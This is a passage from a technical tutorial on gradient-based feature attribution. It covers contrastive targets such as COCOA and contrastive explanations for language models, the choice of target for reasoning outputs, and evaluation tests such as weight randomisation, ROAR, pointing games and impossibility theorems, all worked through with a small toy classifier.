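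The scores are nonzero because the explicand doesn't maximize either similarity. If the corpus contained only the explicand, the gradient of the average similarity to the corpus would be zero, and Vanilla Gradients would explain only the dissimilarity to the foil.

Lin and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, RISE and GradientSHAP in their experiments, but not Vanilla Gradients. GradientSHAP adds noise and averages gradients between the explicand and a baseline. The baseline was always a blurred copy of the explicand.

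#### Insertion and deletion

Lin and colleagues compared explanations using two measures, insertion and deletion. Deletion starts with the full image and replaces its pixels with blurred ones, highest-scoring first. If the scores are good, the tracked quantity should fall quickly, so the area under its curve should be small. Insertion starts with the blurred image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

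In the running example, we can track the probability of A and use zero instead of blurring:

| Order | Deletion curve | Area | Insertion curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 0.705 → 0.245 → 0.333 | 0.382 | 0.333 → 0.787 → 0.705 | 0.653 |
| x₂ first | 0.705 → 0.787 → 0.333 | 0.653 | 0.333 → 0.245 → 0.705 | 0.382 |

Putting x₁ first gives better results on both measures, which agrees with the Vanilla Gradients scores for the probability of A, (0.416, −0.158). The measures use only the ranking of the features, so scores of (100, 99) would give the same results.

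#### The experiments

Lin and colleagues tested two networks that learn without labels, SimCLR trained on ImageNet and SimSiam trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They also tested an ordinary classifier that labels X-rays from the MURA collection as normal or abnormal, using its second-to-last layer as the representation.

The experiments tested explanations of 250 images for each of the first two networks and of 50 X-rays, and all were repeated five times. Each corpus had 100 training images from one class, and each foil had 1,500 random training images. According to the paper's formula, a foil of about 1,060 images is enough to estimate the average similarity to within 0.05 with 99% probability. In further tests, a corpus of one image could give good results, and foil size hardly mattered.

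For the main comparison, Lin and colleagues tracked the probability that a classifier using the representation assigns to the corpus's class. They also tracked COCOA's own target, on which COCOA did well, though they acknowledge that this is unsurprising. The table gives the insertion and deletion areas for Integrated Gradients. "Own similarity" means cosine similarity to the explicand, which Lin and colleagues call label-free.

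| Network and data | Explicand in the corpus's class? | Own similarity | COCOA | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ImageNet | yes | 0.362 / 0.136 | 0.422 / 0.119 | 0.269 / 0.268 |
| SimSiam, CIFAR-10 | yes | 0.403 / 0.249 | 0.386 / 0.230 | 0.329 / 0.329 |
| Classifier, MURA | yes | 0.631 / 0.513 | 0.807 / 0.330 | 0.624 / 0.629 |
| SimSiam, CIFAR-10 | no | 0.061 / 0.079 | 0.099 / 0.059 | 0.070 / 0.070 |
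| Classifier, MURA | no | 0.394 / 0.481 | 0.647 / 0.213 | 0.406 / 0.407 |

COCOA's advantage was largest for the X-rays. When the explicand belonged to the corpus's class, COCOA scored 0.807 on insertion, while the label-free target barely beat random attributions (0.631 against 0.624). Both parts of COCOA's target contributed, since the corpus without a foil scored 0.653 and the explicand's own representation with a foil scored 0.690.

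On CIFAR-10 with Integrated Gradients, COCOA scored lower than the label-free target on insertion (0.386 against 0.403) when the explicand was in the corpus's class, although the confidence intervals overlap. When Lin and colleagues used dot products for both targets, COCOA scored higher (0.379 against 0.343). It also scored higher with GradientSHAP (0.508 against 0.500) and RISE (0.663 against 0.630). The ranking in this case depends on the similarity measure and the attribution method.

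When the explicand came from another class, the label-free target often did worse than random scores. This is expected when, for example, a dog photograph is compared with cats. The label-free scores highlight the pixels that make the photograph resemble itself, and restoring those pixels makes it look less like a cat. The result shows that COCOA can explain similarity to another class, but not that the label-free scores are wrong, because the label-free target was never meant to explain that similarity.

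#### Altered images and captions

COCOA can also compare an altered photograph with the original. Lin and colleagues used each original image as the corpus, random images as the foil and RISE as the attribution method. For a photograph of an English springer spaniel, COCOA highlighted the dog's face in the original and in every altered version that the classifier still labelled correctly. When they rotated the image by 90 degrees, the classifier labelled it a llama, and COCOA highlighted the dog's body instead.

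CLIP represents images and captions in the same space, so the corpus can be text. Lin and colleagues used captions of the form "This is a photo of a P". In a picture with both a bicycle and a car, the heat map highlighted whichever one the caption named, and both "zebra" and "stripes" picked out the zebras. These are a few chosen examples, but they show how a user can ask a question in words through the choice of target. COCOA can't explain resemblance to a corpus that the model has learned nothing about, and Lin and colleagues suggest checking for this first.

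### Explaining the next word

A language model resembles a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a logit and a probability of coming next. A natural target is the log-probability of the token the model generated. That token stays fixed when the program changes the input.

The features are the input tokens, but the gradient refers to the numbers in their embeddings, the lists that the model looks up for them. If e_i is the embedding of token i and g_i is the target's gradient with respect to it, two common ways to get one score per token are:

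- Gradient norm: Σ_k |g_ik|
- Gradient × Input: Σ_k g_ik e_ik

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ in the small classifier are the two numbers in one token's embedding, (1, 1), and that the target is the logit of A minus the logit of B. The gradient is (2, −1), so its L1 norm is 3 and Gradient × Input gives 2 − 1 = 1. If we reverse the target to the logit of B minus the logit of A, the norm is still 3 but Gradient × Input gives −1. We therefore can't tell from the norm which of the two outcomes a token supports.

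Gradient × Input is also linear in the target, so we can add its scores for several output tokens, which we can't do with the norm.

#### One token instead of another

A token's log-probability reflects several decisions at once. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". The word "from" strongly affects this prediction because it rules out verbs without "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than another verb with that ending.

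The target is the model's output for the chosen token minus its output for an alternative, called the foil. If the outputs are logits, this is the same kind of contrast as z_A − z_B in the small classifier. The explanation highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". Grammar determines which earlier word should decide between the two, in this case "teenagers". For the language models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the contrastive scores generally agreed better with these known words than the ordinary scores, which were sometimes no better than random. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the word being predicted.

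This test assumes that the model follows the grammatical rule for the right reason. If GPT-2 had chosen "themselves" because of "many", a correct explanation would have scored badly. Still, changing only the target improved the results greatly, which suggests that much of what the ordinary scores show has little to do with the choice being tested.

They also asked 10 graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted, giving 4,000 answers in all:

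| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| Gradient × Input | 64.0% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive Gradient × Input | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Erasure (setting embeddings to zero) | 63.1% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% |

Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions were significantly better, but by only about 1.5 percentage points. When GPT-2's prediction was wrong, the students' accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected by chance, so the explanations helped little when someone checking a model would need them most.

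The user also has to choose a foil. If there is no obvious alternative, the user can subtract the average logit over the vocabulary. In the running example, the logit of A minus the average logit is 4x₁/3, with a gradient of (1.33, 0). This is two thirds of the gradient of the mean contrast between A and its rivals, which is (2, 0). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the two gradients are almost identical. Subtracting the average therefore has the same weakness as mean contrast, in that it gives a plausible alternative no more weight than a token the model would never generate.

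### Explaining a longer output

For a whole output sequence, the usual target is its log-probability, which is a sum over its tokens:

log p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Here x is the prompt, and each token's probability also depends on the output tokens before it. As Miglani and colleagues explain, Captum uses this target when the user supplies an output. Otherwise, it explains the sequence that the model is most likely to generate. This extends the fixed class to text, provided the program keeps the same sequence when it alters the prompt, because generating new text each time would change the target.

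When a target covers several parts of a generated text, a feature's opposing effects on those parts can cancel out. Miglani and colleagues gave a language model a prompt about Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and used sampled Shapley values to measure how much each detail supported the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". The city scored 1.081 for golf, −0.876 for hiking and −0.270 for cooking. These scores add up to −0.065, so explaining the three hobbies together would make the city seem almost irrelevant.

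The sum also gives more weight to tokens with lower probability. Because of the factor of 1 − p mentioned earlier, a token with a probability of 0.99 contributes only 1% of its log-odds gradient, and a token with a probability of 0.5 contributes half. This helps keep predictable words from dominating the explanation, but a choice between two similarly likely synonyms may count for more than a statement of fact that the model gave a high probability.

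For generated text, Captum can explain targets other than log-probability, such as the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how uncertain the model is. A token with a positive score for entropy makes the model less certain, whichever word comes next.

#### When the model writes out its reasoning

Some language models write a long chain of reasoning before giving an answer. Suppose a prompt asks for the cost of 3 tickets at 40 dollars each, and the model writes "3 × 40 = 120" followed by the answer "120". There are at least three targets to choose from, where r is the reasoning and y is the answer:

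| Target | What happens to the reasoning |
|---|---|
| log p(y given x and r) | It stays fixed, and only the answer is explained |
| log p(r and y given x) | Its tokens are explained together with the answer |
| log p(y given x) | The target averages over all the reasoning the model might have written |

With the first target, the number 40 in the prompt may get a score close to zero, because the model can copy 120 from its own reasoning, which stays fixed when we change the prompt. A reader might wrongly conclude that the ticket price didn't matter. To avoid this, we can also score the reasoning tokens as features, which would show that the answer came from the written calculation. We can then explain that calculation.

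The second target includes the prompt's effect on the reasoning. But if the reasoning is thousands of tokens long, the answer contributes only a tiny part of the sum, so the scores will mostly reflect the wording of the reasoning.

The third target comes closest to what people usually mean when they ask why the model gave an answer. Its probability is a sum over every possible reasoning text:

p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) p(y | x, r)

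No program can add up all of these terms, but differentiating the logarithm suggests a way to estimate the gradient. The gradient equals the average gradient of the second target over reasoning texts that lead to the answer y, weighted by how likely each text is given that answer. We could therefore sample many responses from the model, keep those that end in y, and average their gradients. Each kept response would need one backward pass, and with few responses the average could be very noisy. The gradients would still describe the effects of small changes to embeddings, so they might not predict what happens when the price changes from 40 to 50.

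### Tracing an output through the network

Even with the best target for generated text, attribution scores only the input tokens and leaves out the steps between the prompt and the output. Attribution graphs are meant to show these steps. *Circuit Tracing* introduces a method for building such a graph for one prompt at a time and applies the method to an 18-layer language model. The method first replaces the network's multi-layer perceptrons with a more interpretable substitute trained to imitate them, then traces the individual steps of the computation in this "replacement model". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) use the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

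Like other forms of component attribution, an attribution graph depends on more than γ and x^e because it describes steps inside a particular network. That network is the replacement model, so the graph explains the original model only to the extent that both compute their outputs in the same way. Matching outputs alone can't establish this, since different computations can produce the same output.

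Methods that score a network's internal components often use the same mathematics as feature attribution. Zhang and colleagues list attribution patching, which scores components, alongside Vanilla Gradients as a method based on first derivatives. Choosing a logit rather than a probability as the target can change the ranking of components, just as it can change the ranking of features.

Other researchers avoid choosing a token by explaining the whole output distribution. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, 2026) search for the subnetwork of a given size that best approximates the full model's output. They found that a small subnetwork, made up mostly of early-layer components, can reproduce the part of the distribution that covers the most probable tokens. How much of the network appears to matter may therefore depend on how much of the distribution the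 target includes.

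## How gradient attributions fare in tests

Researchers rarely have a correct answer to compare an attribution with, because they want explanations when they don't know how a network makes its decisions. Cai and colleagues call this the paradox of explanation evaluation. Most tests therefore check something indirect, such as whether the scores predict what happens when the input changes or whether they highlight the object in a photograph.

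### Matching the test to the target

A test that compares scores with changes in the model's output should measure the same target that the scores explain. At (1, 1), the gradient is (2, 1) for the logit of A but (0.416, −0.158) for its probability, so a test that measured the probability would count the correct logit score of x₂ as a mistake.

Iselborn and colleagues explain logits but measure probabilities, which they describe as common practice. Both of their tasks have two classes. The mismatch can affect the ranking and signs of the scores if the network has one logit per class, but not if it has a single logit.

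Even with a single logit, the sizes of the scores differ, which matters for a measure such as Infidelity. Infidelity changes the input at random, uses the scores to predict the change in the target, and averages the squared error:

Infidelity = E[(ε·φ(γ, x^e) − (γ(x^e + ε) − γ(x^e)))²]

Here ε is the random change. When both features rise by 0.01, the gradient of A's logit predicts a change of 0.03, while A's probability rises by only 0.0026. This difference counts as an error in Infidelity unless the program rescales the scores.

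The opposite risk is that a method does well because the test measures the quantity it was designed to capture. Lin and colleagues concede this about the test that tracked COCOA's own target. Deletion tests have a related weakness, since work cited by Cai and colleagues shows that a program can search directly for the order of deletions that changes the prediction most. Such an order would win the test, but it would be chosen to maximise the score rather than to describe the model.

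### Randomising the weights

An attribution map that depends on what a network has learned should change when we remove that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and comparing the maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation hardly did.

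*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which describes several attribution methods as two-player games, reports a version of this test on 565 photographs. The test randomises almost all the weights but keeps the normalisation layers as trained. The table gives the rank correlation between the absolute scores before and after randomisation, so a value near zero means the map changed completely.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
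|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.233 | 0.010 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| LRP, ε rule | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.165 |

VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Of these four methods, plain gradients had the correlation closest to zero on all three networks.

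Integrated Gradients keeps more of its pixel ranking when the weights are randomized, partly because it multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Suppose two pixels in a linear model are 0.9 and 0.1 above a black baseline. With trained weights of 1 and 2, their scores are 0.9 and 0.2. With random weights of −2 and 1, their absolute scores are 1.8 and 0.1. The first pixel still ranks highest, although the ranking by absolute gradient has reversed. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a pixel close to the baseline can contribute little to a linear model even if its weight is large.

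In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) argue against using this test to rank methods. Maps of random noise pass easily, because the maps before and after randomisation have nothing in common. Randomising from the output backwards also leaves the earlier layers intact for most of the test. Units with large activations in those layers are still likely to influence the output strongly, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure.

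*Playing the Network Backward* adds a measure of how the calculation behind a map changes. It treats an attribution as a distribution of routes from the output back to the input, and measures the distance between the distributions for the trained and randomised networks. This distance grew to roughly the level between two unrelated random networks, even where the maps stayed similar, so the calculation can change without a clear change in the map. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't make the map suitable for debugging, since the user sees only the map.

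The test is therefore more useful for ruling out methods that don't suit a purpose than for choosing among the rest. Near-zero correlations show that plain gradients depend on the weights, but not that a user can answer their question from the scores.

### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, searched for changes to photographs that were too small to see and would alter the attribution map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They found such changes for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

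Curvature makes these attacks possible. For a small step, the change in the gradient is roughly the curvature multiplied by the step, and the curvature can be large even if the target itself barely moves. For example, take the one-feature target

γ(x) = x + 0.002 sin(1000x)

The target's slope is 1 + 2 cos(1000x). Moving x from 0 to 0.00314 raises the target by only about 0.003, but the slope drops from 3 to −1. Vanilla Gradients gives the correct slope at both points, so the attack shows only that the gradient describes a very small region and doesn't predict the effect of a step of 0.1, which would raise the target by about 0.1 from either point.

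Later defences make the target smoother. Dombrowski and colleagues (2022) replace each ReLU with softplus, a similar curve without a corner. If we replace the ReLUs only when computing the explanation, the scores describe a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues add a penalty during training that discourages rapid changes in the gradient. This avoids the mismatch by changing the network itself, but may reduce accuracy. They also propose averaging gradients over random changes to the input, which needs no retraining.

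Random noise is a milder test than a deliberate attack, but it can still change gradient maps substantially. *Playing the Network Backward* reports Max-Sensitivity, the largest relative change in a map over 50 noisy copies of an image, averaged over 200 photographs. A value of 1 means the difference between the two maps is as large as the original map. For ResNet-50, the averages were 1.448 for plain gradients, 1.203 for Integrated Gradients, 0.735 for SmoothGrad and 0.292 for Grad-CAM. Every map explained the class given by the photograph's label, so a changing class can't account for these differences. However, the program divided each map by its largest value before comparing, so one unusually bright pixel could rescale the whole map.

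SmoothGrad has a built-in advantage in stability tests because it averages over noise. Stability isn't enough on its own, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. On the vision transformer, a form of LRP had the lowest Max-Sensitivity (0.166), but its ranking also changed the least when the weights were randomised (a correlation of 0.454).

### Removing features and retraining

When we delete the pixels with the highest scores, the prediction may change because the network has lost important evidence or because it has never seen an image with holes in it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these effects in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image and trains a new network on the altered images. The further the new network's accuracy falls,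 the better the explanation is supposed to be. Many popular methods did no better than a random choice of pixels.

Cai and colleagues re-examined ROAR in November 2025 and argued that it underestimates methods that produce signed scores. ROAR removes features in order from the highest score to the lowest, so strongly negative features remain and can still help a new network recognise the class.

The small classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose the data contain three equally common inputs: (1, 1) in class A, (1, 3) in class B and (0, −1) in class C. The classifier gets all three right. For each input, we compute Vanilla Gradients for the probability of its class, then remove either the higher-scoring feature or the other one by setting it to zero.

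| Input and class | Vanilla Gradients | Higher score removed | Only higher score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), A | (0.416, −0.158) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 3), B | (−0.392, 0.199) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| (0, −1), C | (−0.326, −0.283) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

After removal, the three inputs still differ, so a retrained network can classify them with 100% accuracy. Under ROAR, the gradients would look useless, even though their scores are exactly correct. Removing a feature at random would appear better, because removing x₂ turns the inputs for A and B into (1, 0). The retrained network could then reach only about 83% accuracy.

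Every surviving feature in the removal column has a negative score. A negative score doesn't mean that the feature is unrelated to the class, and it can even raise the class's logit. Cai and colleagues call a feature a "weak positive contributor" if it raises the logit of its class but raises the logits of rival classes by more, on a suitable average. If c_k is its contribution to the logit of class k, the condition for class A is

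1 < e^(c_A) < average of e^(c_k) over the other classes

At (1, 1), x₂ contributes 1 to the logit of A, 2 to that of B and 0 to that of C. Without x₂, B and C are equally probable, so the average is (e² + e⁰)/2, or about 4.19. Since e¹ is about 2.72, x₂ meets the condition, and adding it lowers the probability of A from 0.787 to 0.705.

One remedy is to remove features in order of their absolute scores. In one example, Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the features and retrained the model. Accuracy was 6% lower when they removed features by absolute Integrated Gradients score than when they removed them at random, so the scores had identified useful features. But this remedy still fails when the data contain redundant information. In the table, it would remove x₁ from every input, and x₂ alone would still identify the class.

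Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring features and remove the rest, so a good explanation should lead to high accuracy after retraining. In their example, accuracy was more than 20% higher than with ROAR's removal order, although the altered images looked similar. In the table, keeping the higher-scoring feature gives 100% accuracy, compared with 83% for a random choice, so the gradients now pass the test.

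Both versions of the test still retrain the network, which replaces f and therefore γ. The new network's accuracy shows what it can learn from the remaining features, not how the original network used them. Cai and colleagues propose retraining only the final classification layer to keep the network closer to the original. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, this is also about 100 times faster than full retraining.

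### Finding the object

Localisation tests compare an attribution map with a mask that marks the object in an image. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the mask. *Playing the Network Backward* reports results for 565 photographs from 50 classes of ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object masks. On ResNet-50, the hit rate was 0.556 for plain gradients, 0.635 for Integrated Gradients and 0.789 for SmoothGrad. The three methods ranked in the same order on the other networks, but the gaps varied. Plain gradients scored 0.738 on VGG-16, close to SmoothGrad's 0.782, but only 0.361 on the vision transformer, where SmoothGrad scored 0.706.

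Because the brightest pixel can easily be noise, the paper also reports a version of the test that averages each map over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels before finding the maximum. The next table compares both versions with two deletion tests on ResNet-50. The first deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures the class's logit over the first 20% of the deletions. The second removes patches of 39 by 39 pixels. Lower values are better in both deletion tests.

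| Method | Pointing game | Pointing game, blocks | Deleting pixels | Deleting patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | 0.556 | 0.630 | 5.91 | 5.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.635 | 0.743 | 5.83 | 4.95 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 0.919 | 5.17 | 4.43 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.873 | 0.959 | 6.15 | 4.34 |

Of the four methods, Grad-CAM is the best at finding objects and in tests that delete patches, but the worst in tests that delete individual pixels. Its maps are coarse, so they can show which region matters but not which pixels within it. The deletion tests may also put Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage, because it used a black baseline while the tests replaced pixels with the image's average colour.

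Even the rule for ties can affect the result. KernelSHAP gives the same score to every pixel in a region of about 1,000 pixels, and the usual rule counts a hit if any pixel in the highest-scoring region lies inside the mask. Its hit rate on ResNet-50 was 0.965 under this rule, but 0.825 when a single pixel was drawn at random from that region.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested 11 networks on photographs of pets and two collections of chest X-rays. For a mask of K pixels, they took the K highest-scoring pixels and measured what share of them was inside the mask. A random ranking would on average score about the same as the mask's share of the image, which gives a useful point of comparison:

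| Images | Mask's share of image | Vanilla Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.320–0.367 | 0.328–0.358 | 0.313–0.458 |
| X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.247–0.296 | 0.201–0.235 | 0.195–0.349 |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.014–0.033 | 0.018–0.032 | 0.009–0.024 |

The ranges cover the 11 networks. Plain gradients scored only slightly better than chance on the pet images, although nearly all the networks classified those images almost perfectly. On the COVID-19 images, plain gradients scored higher than Integrated Gradients on every network, the reverse of their order in the ImageNet-S tests. The scores for collapsed lungs are near zero partly because the masks are tiny, but some are still about twice the level expected by chance.

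Larger networks did not reliably give better maps. The largest network was significantly better in only 11 of 90 statistical comparisons between networks of different sizes.

Cedro and Chlebus also propose Dual-Polarity Precision, which averages the share of positive attribution inside the mask and the share of negative attribution outside it. The scores for plain gradients were almost all within 0.005 of 0.5, which Cedro and Chlebus interpret as the level of random attribution. But a map with all its positive and negative attribution inside the mask would also score (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, as would any map whose positive and negative attribution have the same distribution over the image.

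Vanilla Gradients are likely to give negative scores to some pixels inside the object's mask, because the sign of a score shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the target. A network that recognises a cat by its stripes could have positive gradients on the light stripes and negative gradients on the dark ones. The negative scores wouldn't be evidence against a cat, so there is no reason to expect them outside the mask.

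Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may classify collapsed lungs using cues outside the marked regions, like the network in the earlier example that recognises boats by the water around them. The low scores could also come from poor attributions, and comparing the attributions with the masks doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Predicting the direction of a change

Iselborn and colleagues designed a test for methods that describe local sensitivity, such as Vanilla Gradients. It builds on Prediction Change, an existing measure that replaces features with baseline values in order of their scores and records the change in the target at each step. Prediction Change is based on the assumption that replacing high-scoring features lowers the target.

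This expectation can be wrong for a gradient. At (1, 1), x₂ has a gradient of −0.158 for the probability of A, so it ranks below x₁. If the baseline value of x₂ is 3, replacing x₂ with it lowers the probability from 0.705 to 0.268. The explanation scores worse on Prediction Change because x₂ had a low score and the drop is large, even though the gradient's negative sign correctly indicated that raising x₂ would lower the probability.

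Their measure, Directed Prediction Change, adds the signs of the attribution and of the replacement. Their description leaves the sign convention for the replacement slightly unclear, but the measure works as intended if we write the step for feature k as

D_k = sign(φ_k) · sign(x_k^e − x_k^b) · (target after − target before)

A negative D then means the attribution predicted the right direction. In the example, both signs are negative and the target changes by −0.437, so D is −0.437 and the gradient predicted the direction correctly. The final score compares the results of replacing features in descending and ascending order of score, and gives early steps more weight.

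The tests covered 4,744 settings of the attribution methods. Besides the skin-lesion images, the data included 8,290 credit records with 20 features each. For each dataset, Iselborn and colleagues trained a linear model and a neural network. The linear models serve as a check because their gradients are exactly right at any distance. Yet under Prediction Change, Vanilla Gradients did only slightly better than random scores on these models, while under the directed version it did much better than the other methods. On the neural networks, the results for different methods overlapped more.

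The directed measure is also faster than Infidelity, which draws random samples. On the images, it needed 40 model evaluations instead of 640, and its median running time was almost ten times shorter. Low Infidelity is good, so a negative correlation means the two measures agree. They agreed moderately, with rank correlations between −0.42 and −0.71. For different settings of LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the input, the correlation ranged from −0.83 to 0.70. The positive value came from the neural network for credit records. Iselborn and colleagues explain this by the narrow spread of the Infidelity scores, which is plausible but hard to confirm without a known correct answer.

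The new measure also has limits as a test of local sensitivity. Replacing a feature with its baseline value can be a large change, and a correct gradient may give the wrong sign for its effect on the target. If the target is flat at the explicand, the gradient is zero, so D is zero however much the replacement changes the target. For images, the program adds the scores and changes over a group of pixels before taking signs, so opposite effects can cancel. Iselborn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is less accurate on images and suggest trying smaller, local changes.

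### What complete and linear methods can't reveal

The tests above use particular networks and data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) instead proves a limit on what methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can reveal.

Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the target, and answers by applying a rule to the attribution scores, such as "a positive score means the target would rise". Under the theorem, no such rule is guaranteed to do better than random guessing if the possible models are varied enough, as neural networks are. In the worst case, however likely a rule is to detect a real rise, it is just as likely to report a rise when the target would fall.

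One feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the explicand 1, and consider four targets:

| Target | Score from any complete method | Vanilla Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 and keeps rising | 1 | 1 |
| Rises from 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls with slope −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.8, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |
| Always equals 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a single feature, completeness means the score must equal the target's value at 1 minus its value at 0. The first three targets therefore get the same score, so a user who sees only the score can't tell them apart, even though a small increase in x raises the first, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged. The argument extends to more features for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values because both are linear. When a target is a sum of one-feature targets, each feature gets the same score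 as it would in its own one-feature target.

Vanilla Gradients is linear but not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It correctly distinguishes the first three targets in the table but gives zero for both the third and the fourth, so it can't show whether the feature accounts for any of the difference from the baseline.

The gradient also can't guarantee whether the target's output will rise or fall when a feature changes by a fixed amount, as the earlier target with a sine wave showed. For any step size the user chooses, a rich enough set of models contains functions whose slope at the explicand gives the wrong direction.

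The theorem concerns the worst case, so the scores may still be better than guesses for ordinary trained networks. If the target is nearly linear between the baseline and the explicand, the sign of an Integrated Gradients score is a good guide to the effect of a small change. But the method's completeness and linearity can't establish that the sign is reliable, so a user needs separate evidence about the model.

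Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then evaluating the model directly. For example, we can test how raising x₂ from 1 to 1.5 affects the probability of A by running the classifier at (1, 1.5). The probability falls from 0.705 to 0.611. This test takes one extra evaluation and no attribution method. When there are many features and possible changes, evaluating them all takes a lot of computation, and the gradient is still useful for choosing which changes to try.

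### Attribution as approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) explain why different tests favour different methods in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* This is the work behind the earlier result that eight attribution methods approximate a model near the explicand with a simpler function. In their account, a method chooses a simple function g to minimise an average error:

E[ℓ(γ, g, x^e, ξ)]

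Here ξ is a random change to the explicand, and its distribution determines which inputs count as nearby. The loss ℓ measures how badly g matches γ at the changed input.

SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients follow from a loss that compares gradients. Let g be linear with coefficients w, and let ξ be normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The average error is

E[‖∇γ(x^e + ξ) − w‖²]

The mean minimises the average squared distance, so w is the average gradient over the noisy inputs, which is what SmoothGrad computes. As σ shrinks to zero, the noisy inputs approach the explicand and the result becomes Vanilla Gradients. For Integrated Gradients, the nearby inputs lie on the line from the baseline to the explicand. For Occlusion, they are inputs with features removed, and the loss compares values of the target instead of gradients.

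Han and colleagues prove that no single method gives the best approximation for every choice of nearby inputs. In the running example, setting x₂ to zero raises the probability of A by 0.082. The Occlusion score of −0.082 matches this exactly, while the gradient of −0.158 predicts a rise almost twice as large. But if x₂ rises by only 0.01, the probability falls by about 0.0016, which the gradient predicts correctly, while the Occlusion score predicts about half that fall.

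A test also chooses which inputs count as nearby, and this can decide the winner in advance. If Infidelity adds independent normal noise to every feature, the scores that minimise it are

E[ε(γ(x^e + ε) − γ(x^e))] / σ² = E[∇γ(x^e + ε)]

The right-hand side is SmoothGrad with the same noise. For a smooth target, no other scores can have lower Infidelity in this test, for any network. Prediction Change replaces features with a baseline, so it favours methods that use that baseline. A user choosing a method from test results therefore needs a test that measures the right target and makes changes similar to the ones they care about.
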